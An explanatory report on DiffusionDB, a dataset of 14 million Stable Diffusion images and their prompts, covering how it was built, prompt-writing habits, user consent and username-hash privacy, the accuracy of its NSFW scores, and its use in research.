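# DiffusionDB: a public dataset of Stable Diffusion prompts and images

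## What is DiffusionDB, and how was it made?

DiffusionDB is a public dataset of 14 million computer-generated images, with the text prompt and settings used to make each one. Early users of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, made the images in August 2022. Six researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) collected them from a public chat server, put the dataset online on 25 October 2022 and presented it in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2023) write in *DiffusionDB* that they built the dataset because such image generators were new, people wrote prompts by trial and error, and it was often unclear why one wording worked and another did not.

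### How a text becomes an image

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture remains. The user can change several settings, which researchers call hyperparameters. The seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, so using the same seed with the same prompt and settings gives exactly the same picture. The step count is the number of rounds of noise removal.

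A higher guidance scale, or CFG scale (for "classifier-free guidance"), makes the picture follow the prompt more strongly. At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program multiplies the difference between them by the guidance scale. A negative value pushes the picture away from the prompt. The sampler setting selects the numerical method for moving from one step to the next. A separate filter blurs the finished picture if it looks NSFW ("not safe for work", meaning sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing).

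Before the public release, people used the model through a server on the chat platform Discord, run by the model's developer, the London company Stability AI. According to Chaudhry's *Stable Diffusion Ultimate Beginner’s Guide*, a manual for these testers, a user typed the command "!dream" in one of the "Dream" channels, followed by the prompt in quotation marks and any settings. A bot, or automated account, ran the model and posted the result and the seed in the channel. By default, it made one image of 512 by 512 pixels, in 50 steps, at a guidance scale of 7. A user could ask for up to nine images at once.

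During the short test, more than 10,000 testers made 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company announced a release to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August and the public release on 22 August, according to the news site ActuIA. It shut down the free Discord bot that month and offered a paid web app, DreamStudio, the technology site Built In reported. The DiffusionDB researchers copied the bot's output after it had been shut down.

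### From chat log to dataset

Students collected the data from 18 to 24 October 2022, for a stipend or course credit. They first ran DiscordChatExporter, a program that saves a Discord channel's history as web pages, on the channels where users could command the bot. They then used Beautiful Soup, a programming library for extracting data from web pages, to match each image to its prompt, settings and seed, the time of the message, and the name of the user who requested it.

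Some of the images were collages. A user who wanted nine pictures in a grid got a single 3-by-3 image file, with each picture made from a different seed but the same prompt and settings. The students split these files with Pillow, an image-processing library, and gave each picture its own seed and filename. To check that images were matched to the right prompts, the team compared a random selection by hand. It did not keep the raw logs, so later users cannot check the rest of the matching against them.

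DiffusionDB stores its images in folders of 1,000. Each folder has an index file in JSON, a plain-text data format, that links every image to its prompt and main settings. Researchers can download one folder or all 14,000. Those who need only the text can use a separate metadata table, which has 13 columns and a row for every image. The team added NSFW scores, replaced the usernames with hashes (fixed strings), and released everything under CC0, a public-domain dedication.

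Hugging Face's *DiffusionDB*, the dataset's page on the site that hosts it, shows three rows of the metadata table. This is one of them:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| image_name | 0c46f719-1679-4c64-9ba9-f181e0eae811.png | Random, unique filename |
| prompt | "a small liquid sculpture, corvette, viscous, reflective, digital art" | The user's text |
| part_id | 1050 | Folder that holds the image |
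| seed | 2026845913 | Number that fixes the starting noise |
| step | 50 | Rounds of noise removal |
| cfg | 7 | Guidance scale |
| sampler | 8 | Code for the sampler "k_lms" |
| width, height | 512, 512 | Size in pixels (two columns) |
| user_name | A string of 64 characters | Username hash |
| timestamp | 2022-08-11 09:05 UTC | Time of generation |
| image_nsfw | 0.0845 | NSFW score of the image |
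| prompt_nsfw | 0.0038 | NSFW score of the prompt |

This user typed a prompt and left every setting at the bot's default. Anyone with the same model weights could enter the row's prompt, seed and settings and get the same picture. Researchers can therefore change one word or setting and hold the rest fixed, which makes the dataset more useful for experiments than a set of captioned images.

According to Hugging Face, the table is missing the username and time for any image that had disappeared from Discord before the team scraped it a second time. The time is also unreliable for images that share the same prompt, size and settings. In the data sheet attached to their paper, however, Wang and colleagues wrote "No data is missing" in answer to a question about whether individual records lack any information.

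### Why 14 million images have only 1.8 million prompts

The dataset comes in two releases. DiffusionDB 2M has 2 million images and 1.5 million unique prompts and takes up 1.6 terabytes. DiffusionDB Large has 14 million images and 1.8 million unique prompts, takes up 6.5 terabytes, and includes everything in the smaller release. The main difference is that the team kept every image from each collage for Large but only one, picked at random, for 2M, to save space and favour variety of prompts. The smaller release was probably the original plan. An early version of *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) already announces 14 million images, but its data sheet and conclusion still describe 2 million.

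Large contains 1,819,808 unique prompts, with about 7.7 images for each. Prompts have multiple images mostly because single requests produced several at once. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same metadata to group all images with the same prompt, user and time into one submission. This gave 2,208,019 submissions, or roughly 6.3 images per submission and 1.2 submissions per unique prompt. The figure of 6.3 may be somewhat too high, because the times in the sample rows go only to the minute, so a user's requests for the same prompt within the same minute would count as one.

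Users also reused prompts with different seeds, guidance scales or samplers. One user submitted the most repeated prompt in the dataset, a request for an image in the style of the sculptor Lynda Benglis, all 1,010 times. Xie and colleagues found that only 16,950 of the unique prompts, under 1%, were entered by more than one user. The prompts entered by the most users included "dream", "test" and "cat", which look more like attempts to try out the bot than requests for a particular picture.

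### How people wrote prompts

Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and drops any beyond the first 75. Wang and colleagues found that prompts of about 6 to 12 tokens were the most common, but there was also a spike at exactly 75, because they counted longer prompts as 75. Many users therefore wrote instructions that had no effect on the picture. Xie and colleagues counted words and punctuation marks instead, and found that the median submission had 26 terms, compared with about two in a typical web search.

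The extra length was mostly about style. Users separated phrases with commas, and an example in the early version of the paper has 15 of them. The first describes a knight approaching a castle, and the other 14 are terms like "vintage", "hyper realistic" and "unreal engine" (a video-game graphics program). Among the most common phrases across the dataset were "highly detailed", "intricate" and the name of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator. Xie and colleagues found the word "detailed" in about 30% of submissions and "artstation", the name of a portfolio website for artists, in about 22%. People believed such words improved the result and copied them from one prompt to the next.

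People don't caption photographs this way, and the model was trained on captions. Xie and colleagues compared the vocabulary of DiffusionDB with a million captions from LAION-400M, an open collection of web images and their captions, and found only 43% of the users' terms in those captions. A larger sample of captions would have included more of the terms, so the figure overstates the gap, but some gap would probably remain.

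An automatic language detector classified 98.3% of the unique prompts as English. German came next with about 5,200 prompts, followed by French, Italian and Spanish. In total, 34 languages had at least 100 prompts each. The smaller counts are probably rough, because the language of a prompt that lists style words and foreign artists' names is hard to detect.

The metadata include times and username hashes, so researchers can also follow one person's attempts in order. Xie and colleagues grouped submissions into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user had paused for more than 30 minutes. The median session had five prompts, and the average was almost 14. Users typically changed about five terms from one prompt to the next. When they replaced a single term, the most common swaps were between "man" and "woman", in either direction, or from one number to the next. Xie and colleagues interpreted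 this as a sign that many users were exploring what else would come out, rather than working toward a picture they already had in mind.

### When the image does not match the prompt

To find Stable Diffusion's failures among 14 million images, Wang and colleagues needed an automatic measure of whether an image fits its prompt. They used CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model that converts texts and images into lists of numbers, here 768 each. It is trained to produce similar lists for an image and a text that describes it. If we treat each list as an arrow, the cosine distance between two lists is one minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so it is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

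Across the dataset, the distance between prompt and image averaged 0.7123, with a standard deviation of 0.0413. The average is high because CLIP places texts and images in somewhat different regions, so the distances are informative only when pairs are compared with each other. Wang and colleagues selected pairs more than four standard deviations above the average (a distance of about 0.878 or more), leaving out images that the NSFW filter had blurred. This gave 13,411 seriously mismatched, or "bad", pairs, about one in a thousand. They describe the distances as normally distributed, but a normal distribution would put fewer than 450 of 14 million pairs that far above the average, about one-thirtieth of the number they found.

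Unusual settings explain many of them. In a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a bad pair to each setting, lower guidance, fewer steps, smaller width and smaller height all went with worse matches (p < 0.0001 for each). With this many images even a tiny effect would pass that test, and the individual cases are easier to learn from:

- A prompt about Superman at a guidance scale of -1, with everything else at the default, produced a bowl of soup.
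- A prompt about a plague doctor with only 2 steps produced a blur.
- An image of 64 by 512 pixels bore little relation to its prompt. The model worked natively at 512 by 512, and Chaudhry warned testers that every other shape was a workaround.

Not all of these seem to be errors of the model. Chaudhry told users that 10 steps were enough for a first look at the composition and that negative guidance would give the "opposite" of the prompt, so someone who chose a guidance scale of -1 may well have got what they wanted.

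About 1,100 unique bad pairs had every setting close to its default, which makes them harder to explain. Most had prompts that were very short, not in English, or made up mainly of emojis. The model's training images came mostly with English descriptions, which would explain the trouble with other languages. However, Stable Diffusion processes prompts with the same CLIP text encoder that is used to measure the distance. If that encoder represents a Turkish sentence or a row of emojis badly, the distance will be large whatever the picture looks like. A few meaningful English sentences also led to unexpected images, and for those Wang and colleagues suggest that later researchers look for wrong labels in the training data. They say the distance measures how well an image fits its prompt, not the image's quality, so a dull or ugly picture of the right thing would pass.

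### Whose prompts these are

The researchers did not test whether their sample represents the server or people who use image generators in general. It probably does not, because the users had joined a test before the public could run the model, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they were AI art enthusiasts with experience using other generators. Novices and specialists may write quite different prompts, so the dataset is a poor guide to how a radiologist, for example, would ask for a medical image. This matters for studies that treat the prompts as evidence about society. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024), for example, uses all 1.8 million prompts to examine how people portray gender, but its results apply primarily to these testers.

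A minority of users made many of the submissions. Xie and colleagues counted 10,380 users with a median of 62 submissions each, but the mean is above 210, and the largest total under a single name is 19,556. That name may not be one person, since all deleted accounts share one label. Any count of popular phrases or artists therefore leans towards the habits of the heaviest users, unless a researcher corrects for it.

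DiffusionDB probably holds only part of what the testers made in August, since at 1.7 million images a day they would have needed little more than eight days to make 14 million. The server also limited what reached the dataset. It had rules against NSFW images and personal information, everyone in a channel could see a user's prompts, and moderators had about two months to delete messages before the October export. People writing prompts privately on their own computers had none of these constraints.

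DiffusionDB is also limited to images from version 1 of Stable Diffusion, and prompting habits that suited that model may not carry over to others. Users of rival generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, for instance, relied less on comma-separated phrases. The label "version 1" is also imprecise. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* recommended version 1.4 of the weights, after researchers had received 1.3, and the metadata table has no column for which weights the bot was running on a given day. Someone trying to regenerate an image from its row may therefore need to test more than one set of weights.

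Prompting has also changed since DiffusionDB's prompts were collected in August 2022. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) studied nearly six million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024 on CivitAI, a site where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. The wording grew steadily more repetitive over those seven months as users adopted the same popular tags, even when the monthly samples compared were of equal size. DiffusionDB covers only one month, so it cannot show this kind of change, and the phrases popular then are a weak guide to what people type now.

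## Did the users consent, and how well are they protected?

The people who typed the prompts did not know that researchers would collect them. Wang and colleagues argue that the users had still agreed to this by accepting Stability AI's terms for using the bot. Under those terms, users agreed "to forfeit all intellectual property rights claims" to anything they provided or received through the service, which put both prompts and images in the public domain under CC0. Stability AI also told users that anyone could use the images for any purpose.

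Wang and colleagues also point out that the server was open to the public, that its rules forbade personal information in prompts, and that moderators deleted messages that broke the rules. To protect users' privacy, they published hashes in place of usernames and set up an online form where people could ask them to remove an image. They rated the risk of harm "minimal" because the data were already public.

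They also filled in a data sheet, a standard questionnaire for people who publish datasets. Several of their answers bear on consent and privacy:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the team notify the users? | No |
| Did the users consent? | Yes, by using the tool |
| Did an ethics board review the work? | No |
| Did anyone analyse the possible impact on the users? | No |
| Can anyone identify individuals from the dataset, directly or indirectly? | No |

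On the conference's checklist, Wang and colleagues answered that the work was not research with human participants, so they marked the questions about consent and ethics approval as not applicable. An ethics board might have agreed, because US federal rules on human-subjects research mainly protect private information about identifiable people, and people can expect little privacy in a public chat channel. But no board considered whether a permanent record of each person's requests might need more care than the chat it came from.

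### Does giving up copyright amount to consent?

A copyright waiver settles who may copy a work. A user who gave up all rights to a picture of a castle could not complain if a stranger printed it on a T-shirt, but that doesn't mean the user agreed to let researchers record which pictures they asked for, in what order and at what time. Such facts aren't anyone's intellectual property, so the waiver doesn't cover them. People who apply CC0 to a work also give up privacy and publicity rights in their own likeness if the work shows it, but CC0 has no clause about studying their behaviour.

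The public setting is a better argument than the waiver. Anyone could join the server and read the prompts, and others were already collecting Stable Diffusion images. Wang and colleagues mention Lexica, a search engine that covered more than 5 million of these images and their prompts. A tester who knew about Lexica had little reason to expect prompts to stay within the server.

Publication in the dataset took away some of the control users had over their public Discord posts. They could delete a message from Discord, but not from copies of the dataset that other people had downloaded.

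Discord's own rules also weaken the argument that users should have expected someone to copy their messages in bulk. Its terms of service from March 2022 prohibited scraping without the company's written consent. Wang and colleagues cite Stability AI's terms and the server's rules, but they don't cite Discord's terms or mention any permission from Discord. Stability AI ran the server but didn't own the platform, so its terms could not have given that permission. Any breach would be a matter between the researchers and Discord, and would not in itself show that any user was harmed.

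The terms therefore give good grounds for republishing the prompts and images as works, but they are weak evidence that the users consented to research. The data sheet gives no other evidence of that consent.

### What a hashed username hides

The team used SHA-256, a function that turns any text into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same result, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the result.

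Hashing protects a long random password well but a username much less, because an attacker can hash a list of likely names and look for the results in the table. In 2022, a Discord name consisted of a name the user had chosen, a # sign and four digits, so each chosen name had at most 10,000 versions. A high-end graphics card can compute around ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, enough to try every version of a million names in about a second. An attacker who had been on the server would not need to guess, because Discord showed the full name of anyone who posted. A laptop could hash the names of all 10,000 or so testers in a fraction of a second.

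On the dataset's Hugging Face page, Wang and colleagues give the example of the account xiaohk#3146, whose hash starts with "e285b7ef". The dataset's uploader also goes by xiaohk, so the account presumably belongs to a member of the team. Anyone can search the table for that hash and read any prompts the account submitted.

A salt, an extra string that the publisher adds to every name before hashing, could have prevented this kind of guessing. As long as the publisher keeps it secret, outsiders can't compute the right hash even for a name they know. Wang and colleagues mention no salt in the paper or on the dataset's page, where they describe the column as a SHA-256 hash. *Loading script for DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) only reads in hashes that the team had computed earlier, so it doesn't show whether they used one. Their printed example offers a way to check. If hashing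 "xiaohk#3146" with an ordinary SHA-256 tool gives the printed string, the team used no salt.

Wang and colleagues write that they "anonymized" the usernames, but regulators use that word more strictly. In *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that hashes can still be used to identify and track people. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are classed as pseudonymised, not anonymous, if connecting them to a person requires additional information that is kept separate and secure. Pseudonymised data remain personal data for anyone with reasonable means of making that connection, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one recipient but not for another.

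The additional information needed to identify DiffusionDB's users is a list of Discord names, which thousands of people could see. Without a secret salt, the hashes may therefore not meet even the GDPR's definition of pseudonymisation. The GDPR may not apply to a dataset from an American university, but each hash is still a pseudonym in the ordinary sense, a second name that stays attached to one person.

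The hash would be a pseudonym even if nobody could reverse it, because each account has a single hash that connects everything it submitted, often dozens of requests. Wang and colleagues recommend using this connection, together with the timestamps, to study how people develop their prompts and what they prefer. Outsiders can use it too. If someone posted a picture and its prompt on social media under their real name, a reader could find the prompt in DiffusionDB, copy the hash beside it and list the person's other prompts.

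AOL did something similar in 2006, when it released the web searches of about 650,000 people with numbers in place of their names. *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches. Image prompts probably reveal less than web searches, since most describe imaginary scenes. But people also use image generators for fantasies they would not want an employer to read.

No one appears to have publicly reported identifying a DiffusionDB user. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / poloclub/diffusiondb issues and pull requests*, from about late 2024, lists 22 entries for the project's code repository, and none of the titles is about re-identification. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no user has been identified, because anyone who did it for a bad reason would keep quiet, and the user might never find out.

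Wang and colleagues could have reduced the risk by giving each user a random number instead of a hash of their username. Researchers could still have followed one person's prompts, but guessing usernames would not have revealed who wrote them. The hash may make removal requests easier, however, because the team can hash a user's old username to find everything they made, even without the raw logs.

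### The people named in the prompts

Users chose to type their prompts in public, but the people they wrote about, including politicians, film stars and living artists, did not consent. A user's CC0 waiver can't cover them, because CC0 explicitly makes anyone who reuses a work responsible for clearing other people's rights in it.

Hashing does not protect people named in the prompts, because anyone can search the text for their names. This also makes it hard to see why Wang and colleagues answered "No" to the data sheet's question about whether anyone could identify individuals from the dataset. They may have been thinking only of the users.

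A private person whose name a former partner typed into the bot shouldn't have to put up with as much comment and caricature as a public figure. Wang and colleagues expect sensitive information to be rare because the server's rules forbade it and moderators enforced them, but they don't report checking how much there is. Some NSFW images got through even though the same moderators enforced a ban on them. Personal information is probably harder to catch, because a moderator can recognise a nude at a glance but can't tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a real person.

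The removal form accepts reports of harmful content from anyone, so people can use it to report prompts that contain their names, but only if they know the dataset exists.

### Images deleted from Discord

Images that had disappeared from Discord before the team's second scrape have no username or time in the metadata table, but their prompts, settings and image files are still in the dataset.

The deletions in DiffusionDB 2M must have happened within about four weeks, because the first scrape began on 18 October 2022 and Hugging Face recorded the last change to that release's metadata table on 14 November. The blank fields don't show who deleted an image. It may have been a user who regretted posting it or a moderator who found that it broke the rules. The team could see from its own data that someone with authority over the message had taken it down, but published the row anyway.

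Unlike the other rows, these have no hash, so nobody can use the table to connect them with the user's other prompts. Deleting an image from Discord at the right moment therefore hid who had made it, but the image and its prompt stayed public.

### Has anyone managed to get an image removed?

In the data sheet, Wang and colleagues promised to watch the removal form and update the dataset "bimonthly", which can mean every two months or twice a month. In the GitHub instructions, they promised only to update it "periodically".

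Hugging Face keeps a public log of every change to the dataset's files. In a copy from about May 2024, all but three of the entries date from the first month, up to 24 November 2022. The other three are:

- January 2023: a fix for a security problem with one of the image archives.
- May 2023: a fix for an error in reading the times.
- January 2024: a new sample of images for the site's viewer.

Even at one update every two months, the team would have made about nine by then.

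No entry mentions a removal, but this doesn't prove that the team ignored requests. The form is private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used it, and few people would ask for a removal from a dataset they had never heard of. The team could also have removed something and described the change vaguely.

The history of the 2M metadata table is more informative, because deleting a row changes the file. In a copy from July 2024, the last change was dated 14 November 2022, three weeks after the release. So the team deleted no prompts from the table for at least the next year and a half. If it took down an image from the 2M release in that time, the prompt and the username hash stayed public.

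Removing an item from the dataset would also leave other copies in circulation. Wang and colleagues promised in the data sheet to keep supporting older versions, and Hugging Face normally keeps earlier versions of files available for download. CC0 allows anyone to republish the data, and people have. For example, Hugging Face hosts one user's copy of what its title describes as a random 10,000 items, and the team has no control over it. People who downloaded the dataset in 2022 may never check for a newer version.

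### Can people still get the dataset?

DiffusionDB was still on Hugging Face in late May 2026, but kkkk65 reported in *Dataset Viewer issue* that the preview on its page had stopped working. The dataset depends on a loading script, a small program that fetches the files and matches each image to its row in the table. wintercoming6 had earlier run into the same error and learned, in *Dataset Viewer issue*, that Hugging Face no longer accepted such scripts in its viewer, for security reasons, and would soon phase them out of its software library too. Version 4 of that library, released in July 2025, dropped support for them.

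The loading command that Wang and colleagues recommend therefore fails with current versions of the library. Researchers can install an older version and allow it to run the script. The software package wibench, which uses DiffusionDB as one of its image sources, loads the data this way. Converting the dataset to a format that needs no script would fix the problem permanently. In October 2024, DRRK0 offered the team a partial conversion in *Convert dataset to Parquet*, covering two samples of 1,000 images, but the team had not accepted it by that December.

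Anyone can still download the files directly. The image folders are ordinary Zip archives, and a few lines of code will open the metadata table without the script. The table is also a much smaller download than the images, so the prompts, times and username hashes are easier to get.

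## What does it show about misuse, and how reliable are its safety labels?

Some testers used Stable Diffusion to make degrading pictures of politicians, sexualised pictures of famous women and illustrations of false news stories. Wang and colleagues found examples of each by searching the prompts, but did not measure how common they were. They also gave every prompt and image an NSFW score so researchers could filter out unsafe material. At the cut-off they tested, most flagged items are harmless, and the image score misses roughly 70% of the NSFW images.

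### Politicians, celebrities and false news

Wang and colleagues looked for famous people in the prompts using named-entity recognition, which picks out the names of people, places and organisations in a text. More than 65,000 images came from prompts that included "Donald Trump", and more than 48,000 from prompts that included "Joe Biden". Some of these prompts ridiculed politicians or described them under arrest. Female celebrities' names were the next most common after those of artists and influential politicians, and some prompts put these women in sexual scenes. Wang and colleagues write that these could count as nonconsensual pornography.

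The researchers found misinformation in DiffusionDB by keyword search. One prompt illustrated a conspiracy theory about vaccines, which they feared could damage trust in medicine. Another described an invented scene from Russia's war in Ukraine, which could serve as propaganda.

The two totals for politicians are about 0.5% and 0.3% of the dataset. They count images, so they don't show how many people made them or why. At the dataset's average of 7.7 images per prompt, 65,000 images would take about 8,400 different prompts, and one person could have written hundreds of them. A prompt for an ordinary oil painting of Trump counts the same as one for a fake arrest. But the totals leave out prompts that used only a surname or a nickname.

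Wang and colleagues give examples of celebrity and misinformation prompts, but no totals. A keyword search finds only what the searcher thought to look for, so it can show that such prompts exist but not what share of the dataset they make up. The data also don't show whether anyone passed an image off as real. The person who typed the vaccine prompt may have believed the theory, been mocking it, or just wanted to see whether the bot would draw it.

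To estimate a rate of misuse, someone would have to define misuse, draw prompts at random and label them by hand. The resulting rate would apply only to prompts that the moderators had left on the server.

### How users described women and men

For *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, two researchers at Tallinn University searched the prompts for words like "woman", "girl" and "gal", or "man", "boy" and "guy", and dropped prompts that mentioned both sexes. This left 1,606,013 images of women and 779,200 of men, together about a sixth of the dataset. The median prompt was longer for women than for men, and more users made images of women.

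The researchers then trained a logistic regression model to guess from the other words whether a prompt was about a woman or a man. It was right a little over three quarters of the time when tested on nearly equal numbers of each. The words that pointed most strongly to women included "beautiful", "sexy" and "pretty", while "masculine", "bearded" and "handsome" pointed to men. The accuracy figures may be provisional, because the text still contains a reminder to "update the numbers later".

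Some of the results probably come from the choice of keywords, which include "gal" and "guy". The terms most strongly associated with women included the name of the actress Gal Gadot, and those for men included the name of the portrait artist Guy Denning. A prompt for a landscape in Denning's style could therefore count as a picture of a man. The researchers also list "iron" and "burning" as words of strength and power that users applied to men, but these may come from the superhero Iron Man and the Burning Man festival.

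The main finding, that users asked for fairly stereotyped women and men, is more secure because the contrast between "beautiful" and "bearded" doesn't depend on such coincidences. The dataset doesn't record users' gender, so it can't show whether men and women wrote different prompts. The study also reveals little about the sexualised celebrity prompts, because the search missed any prompt that named an actress without using one of the keywords.

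### How the NSFW scores work

The prompt score comes from Detoxify, a free program for detecting abusive comments, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Wang and colleagues used either the toxic or the sexually explicit probability, whichever was higher. Detoxify was trained on website comments and tends to mark any text with swear words as toxic, whatever its tone. A prompt describes an image rather than addressing another person, and it can describe a gruesome scene in polite language.

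The image score comes from a different classifier, which sorts pictures into five types: drawing, neutral, hentai (sexual anime or manga), sexual and porn. The score is the sum of the probabilities of the last three. None of the five types covers violence, so a picture of a massacre can score close to zero, even though Wang and colleagues count violent content as NSFW.

A score that covers only sexual content can miss many other NSFW images. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) includes figures for a safety benchmark of 4,703 user prompts, where 41% of the resulting images were NSFW but only 16% contained nudity. The rest were violent or frightening. Only 1.5% of the prompts had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so their wording was a poor guide to what the images would contain. These prompts came from searches for NSFW terms,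 so the percentages don't carry over to DiffusionDB, but its sexual-content scores and prompt wording probably also miss some NSFW images.

Images that Stable Diffusion's own filter had already blurred have a score of 2.0. Wang and colleagues detected them by checking for sharp edges, which blurred images lack, and the method made no mistakes on 50,000 random images. Because 2.0 is a code rather than a probability, averaging the column without removing these values gives too high a figure.

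### How often the scores are wrong

A classifier's precision is the share of flagged items that are NSFW, and its recall is the share of NSFW items that it flags. To measure both, Wang and colleagues labelled 2,000 prompts and 5,000 images by hand, and counted a classifier score above 0.5 as a flag. Few items in the dataset score that high, so they chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged items.

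This choice makes the raw recall much too high. Unflagged items are half of the sample but the great majority of the dataset, so the sample underrepresents the NSFW items that the classifier missed. Wang and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the number of misses by a constant. Their results imply that the constant was about 11 for prompts and 80 for images. Precision needs no correction because it depends only on the flagged items.

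| | Prompts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled by hand | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.3604 | 0.315 |
| Raw recall | 0.9565 | 0.9722 |
| Adjusted recall | 0.6661 | 0.3037 |
| *Derived: NSFW items among 1,000 flagged* | about 360 | about 315 |
| *Derived: NSFW items missed for every 1,000 flagged* | about 180 | about 720 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Of 1,000 flagged prompts, about 360 are NSFW. If those are 66.61% of all the NSFW prompts, there are about 540 in total, so the classifier missed about 180. For images, the same calculation gives 315 found and about 720 missed. A researcher who deleted every image with a score above 0.5 would therefore lose about two harmless images for every NSFW one and still leave most of the NSFW images in the dataset.

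The adjusted recall is also imprecise. If the samples were split evenly, as Wang and colleagues describe, it depends on only about 16 missed prompts and 22 missed images. With counts this small, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.78 for prompts and 0.23 to 0.42 for images.

These counts also allow a rough estimate of how much NSFW material the dataset contains. Of the 2,500 unflagged images, 22 (0.9%) were NSFW. At that rate, the classifier would have missed about 120,000 NSFW images in DiffusionDB Large. Adding the ones it catches gives about 180,000, or 1.3% of the dataset. The true number could easily be 50% higher or much lower. It also doesn't measure misuse, since many nude images harm nobody and a fake news picture may contain nothing NSFW.

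Wang and colleagues conclude that both detectors are "progressive classifiers", apparently meaning that they flag too readily. That fits the low precision but not the image detector's recall of 0.30. They suggest the prompt detector's recall is low because of the fixed cut-off, or because its definition of NSFW differs from theirs. They don't discuss the image detector's recall, which is less than half as high. A difference in definitions could explain that too. If the people labelling the images counted violent ones as NSFW, the classifier would have missed many of them because it has no category for violence. The paper doesn't include the labelling rules, so this is hard to check.

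On the dataset's page, Wang and colleagues tell researchers to choose their own cut-off for the NSFW scores. A lower cut-off would catch more NSFW images but also flag more harmless ones. They published error rates only for a cut-off of 0.5, so anyone who needs a reliably clean subset will have to label their own sample.

### Which harmless images get flagged?

One of the three sample rows on the dataset's page has an image score of 0.69 but a prompt score of only 0.11. The prompt asks for a sculpture of a tall alien on a romantic date with a smiling woman in an Italian restaurant. The picture may be more explicit than the prompt, but the image score looks like the kind of false alarm we would expect with a precision of 0.315.

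Safety classifiers may be especially likely to flag harmless pictures of women. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers on more than 22,000 safe photographs of people. All three wrongly flagged women more often than men. The gap was largest on a collection of web photographs, where a classifier based on CLIP flagged 18.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men. Most of the women were doing ordinary things like playing sport, eating or posing for the camera.

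Leu and colleagues did not test DiffusionDB's classifier. The most similar one they audited uses a different network but sorts images into nearly the same five types. It flagged 1.2% of the women and 0.2% of the men in the web photographs. They counted an image as flagged only if the probability of porn alone was above 0.7. DiffusionDB's score adds the probabilities of three types, and the cut-off was 0.5, so a similar network would flag more harmless images under those rules.

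If DiffusionDB's classifier has the same bias, filtering by its score would remove a disproportionate number of harmless pictures of women. Anyone comparing how users portrayed women and men should check whether the results change when the flagged images are included.

### Is DiffusionDB more explicit than other collections?

Chen and Zou (2023), in *TWIGMA*, collected about 800,000 images posted on Twitter from 2021 to March 2023 under hashtags for AI art. They used the same NSFW detector to compare these with samples from DiffusionDB, the web-image collection LAION and a set of human artworks. They reported a substantial number of likely NSFW images in the Twitter and LAION collections, but did not say the same of DiffusionDB. They charted the scores but gave no percentages.

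Chen and Zou also arranged the images by visual similarity. The Twitter images included a dense group, often NSFW and in styles such as anime, that was missing from DiffusionDB. The Discord server's rules, filter and moderators probably explain part of the difference. Twitter users also had a wider choice of models, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people had trained further on anime. DiffusionDB therefore probably understates how much explicit material people made once they could run image generators privately.

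The detector seems to be the same CLIP-based one that wrongly flagged 18.5% of women in the audit, so some of the "likely NSFW" images on Twitter may be harmless. But Chen and Zou also had four volunteers look at samples of the Twitter images, and they found that two of the ten groups were mainly explicit pictures of women.

Zheng, Simsar and colleagues (2024) studied 6.8 million images from the art site Artbreeder and wrote in *Stylebreeder* that DiffusionDB, TWIGMA and their own dataset all contain "a substantial amount of potentially NSFW content". They copied the DiffusionDB scores from Chen and Zou's chart, so this is a second reading of the same measurements. Their description is compatible with the earlier one, since 1.3% is a small share but would still be well over 100,000 images.

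Zheng and colleagues found prompts on Artbreeder that ridiculed Trump and Biden or put celebrities in sexual scenes, so these uses were not limited to the Discord testers. They also released their data more cautiously, using a separate safety model to filter the public version and requiring researchers who want the unfiltered images to explain on a form how they will use them. Anyone can download all of DiffusionDB, which is unfiltered unless they apply a cut-off themselves.

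## How has safety research used these prompts?

Safety researchers mostly test image generators on other prompts from the Stable Diffusion Discord server, and seem to rarely use DiffusionDB itself. Their usual test set is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which contains 4,703 prompts that a different team found through the search engine Lexica. DiffusionDB has a clearer role in preference learning, where researchers train a model to predict which images people will like.

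### Does anyone use DiffusionDB directly?

Researchers need unsafe prompts to test concept erasure, which means changing a trained image model, or steering it as it generates, so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. They also need them to train NSFW filters and for red-teaming, which means looking for inputs that make a model produce harmful output. No clear example has been found of a paper that took its prompts from DiffusionDB for any of these purposes, and several papers that seemed likely to have done so cite other sources.

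For *DiffGuard* (2024), El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues trained a text filter on about 250,000 short texts. They wrote that public collections of explicit prompts were scarce, so they assembled their own from web image captions, Wikipedia comments, IMDb's parental guides and the titles of gore videos, among other sources. They don't list DiffusionDB as a source, although it had been online for two years by then.

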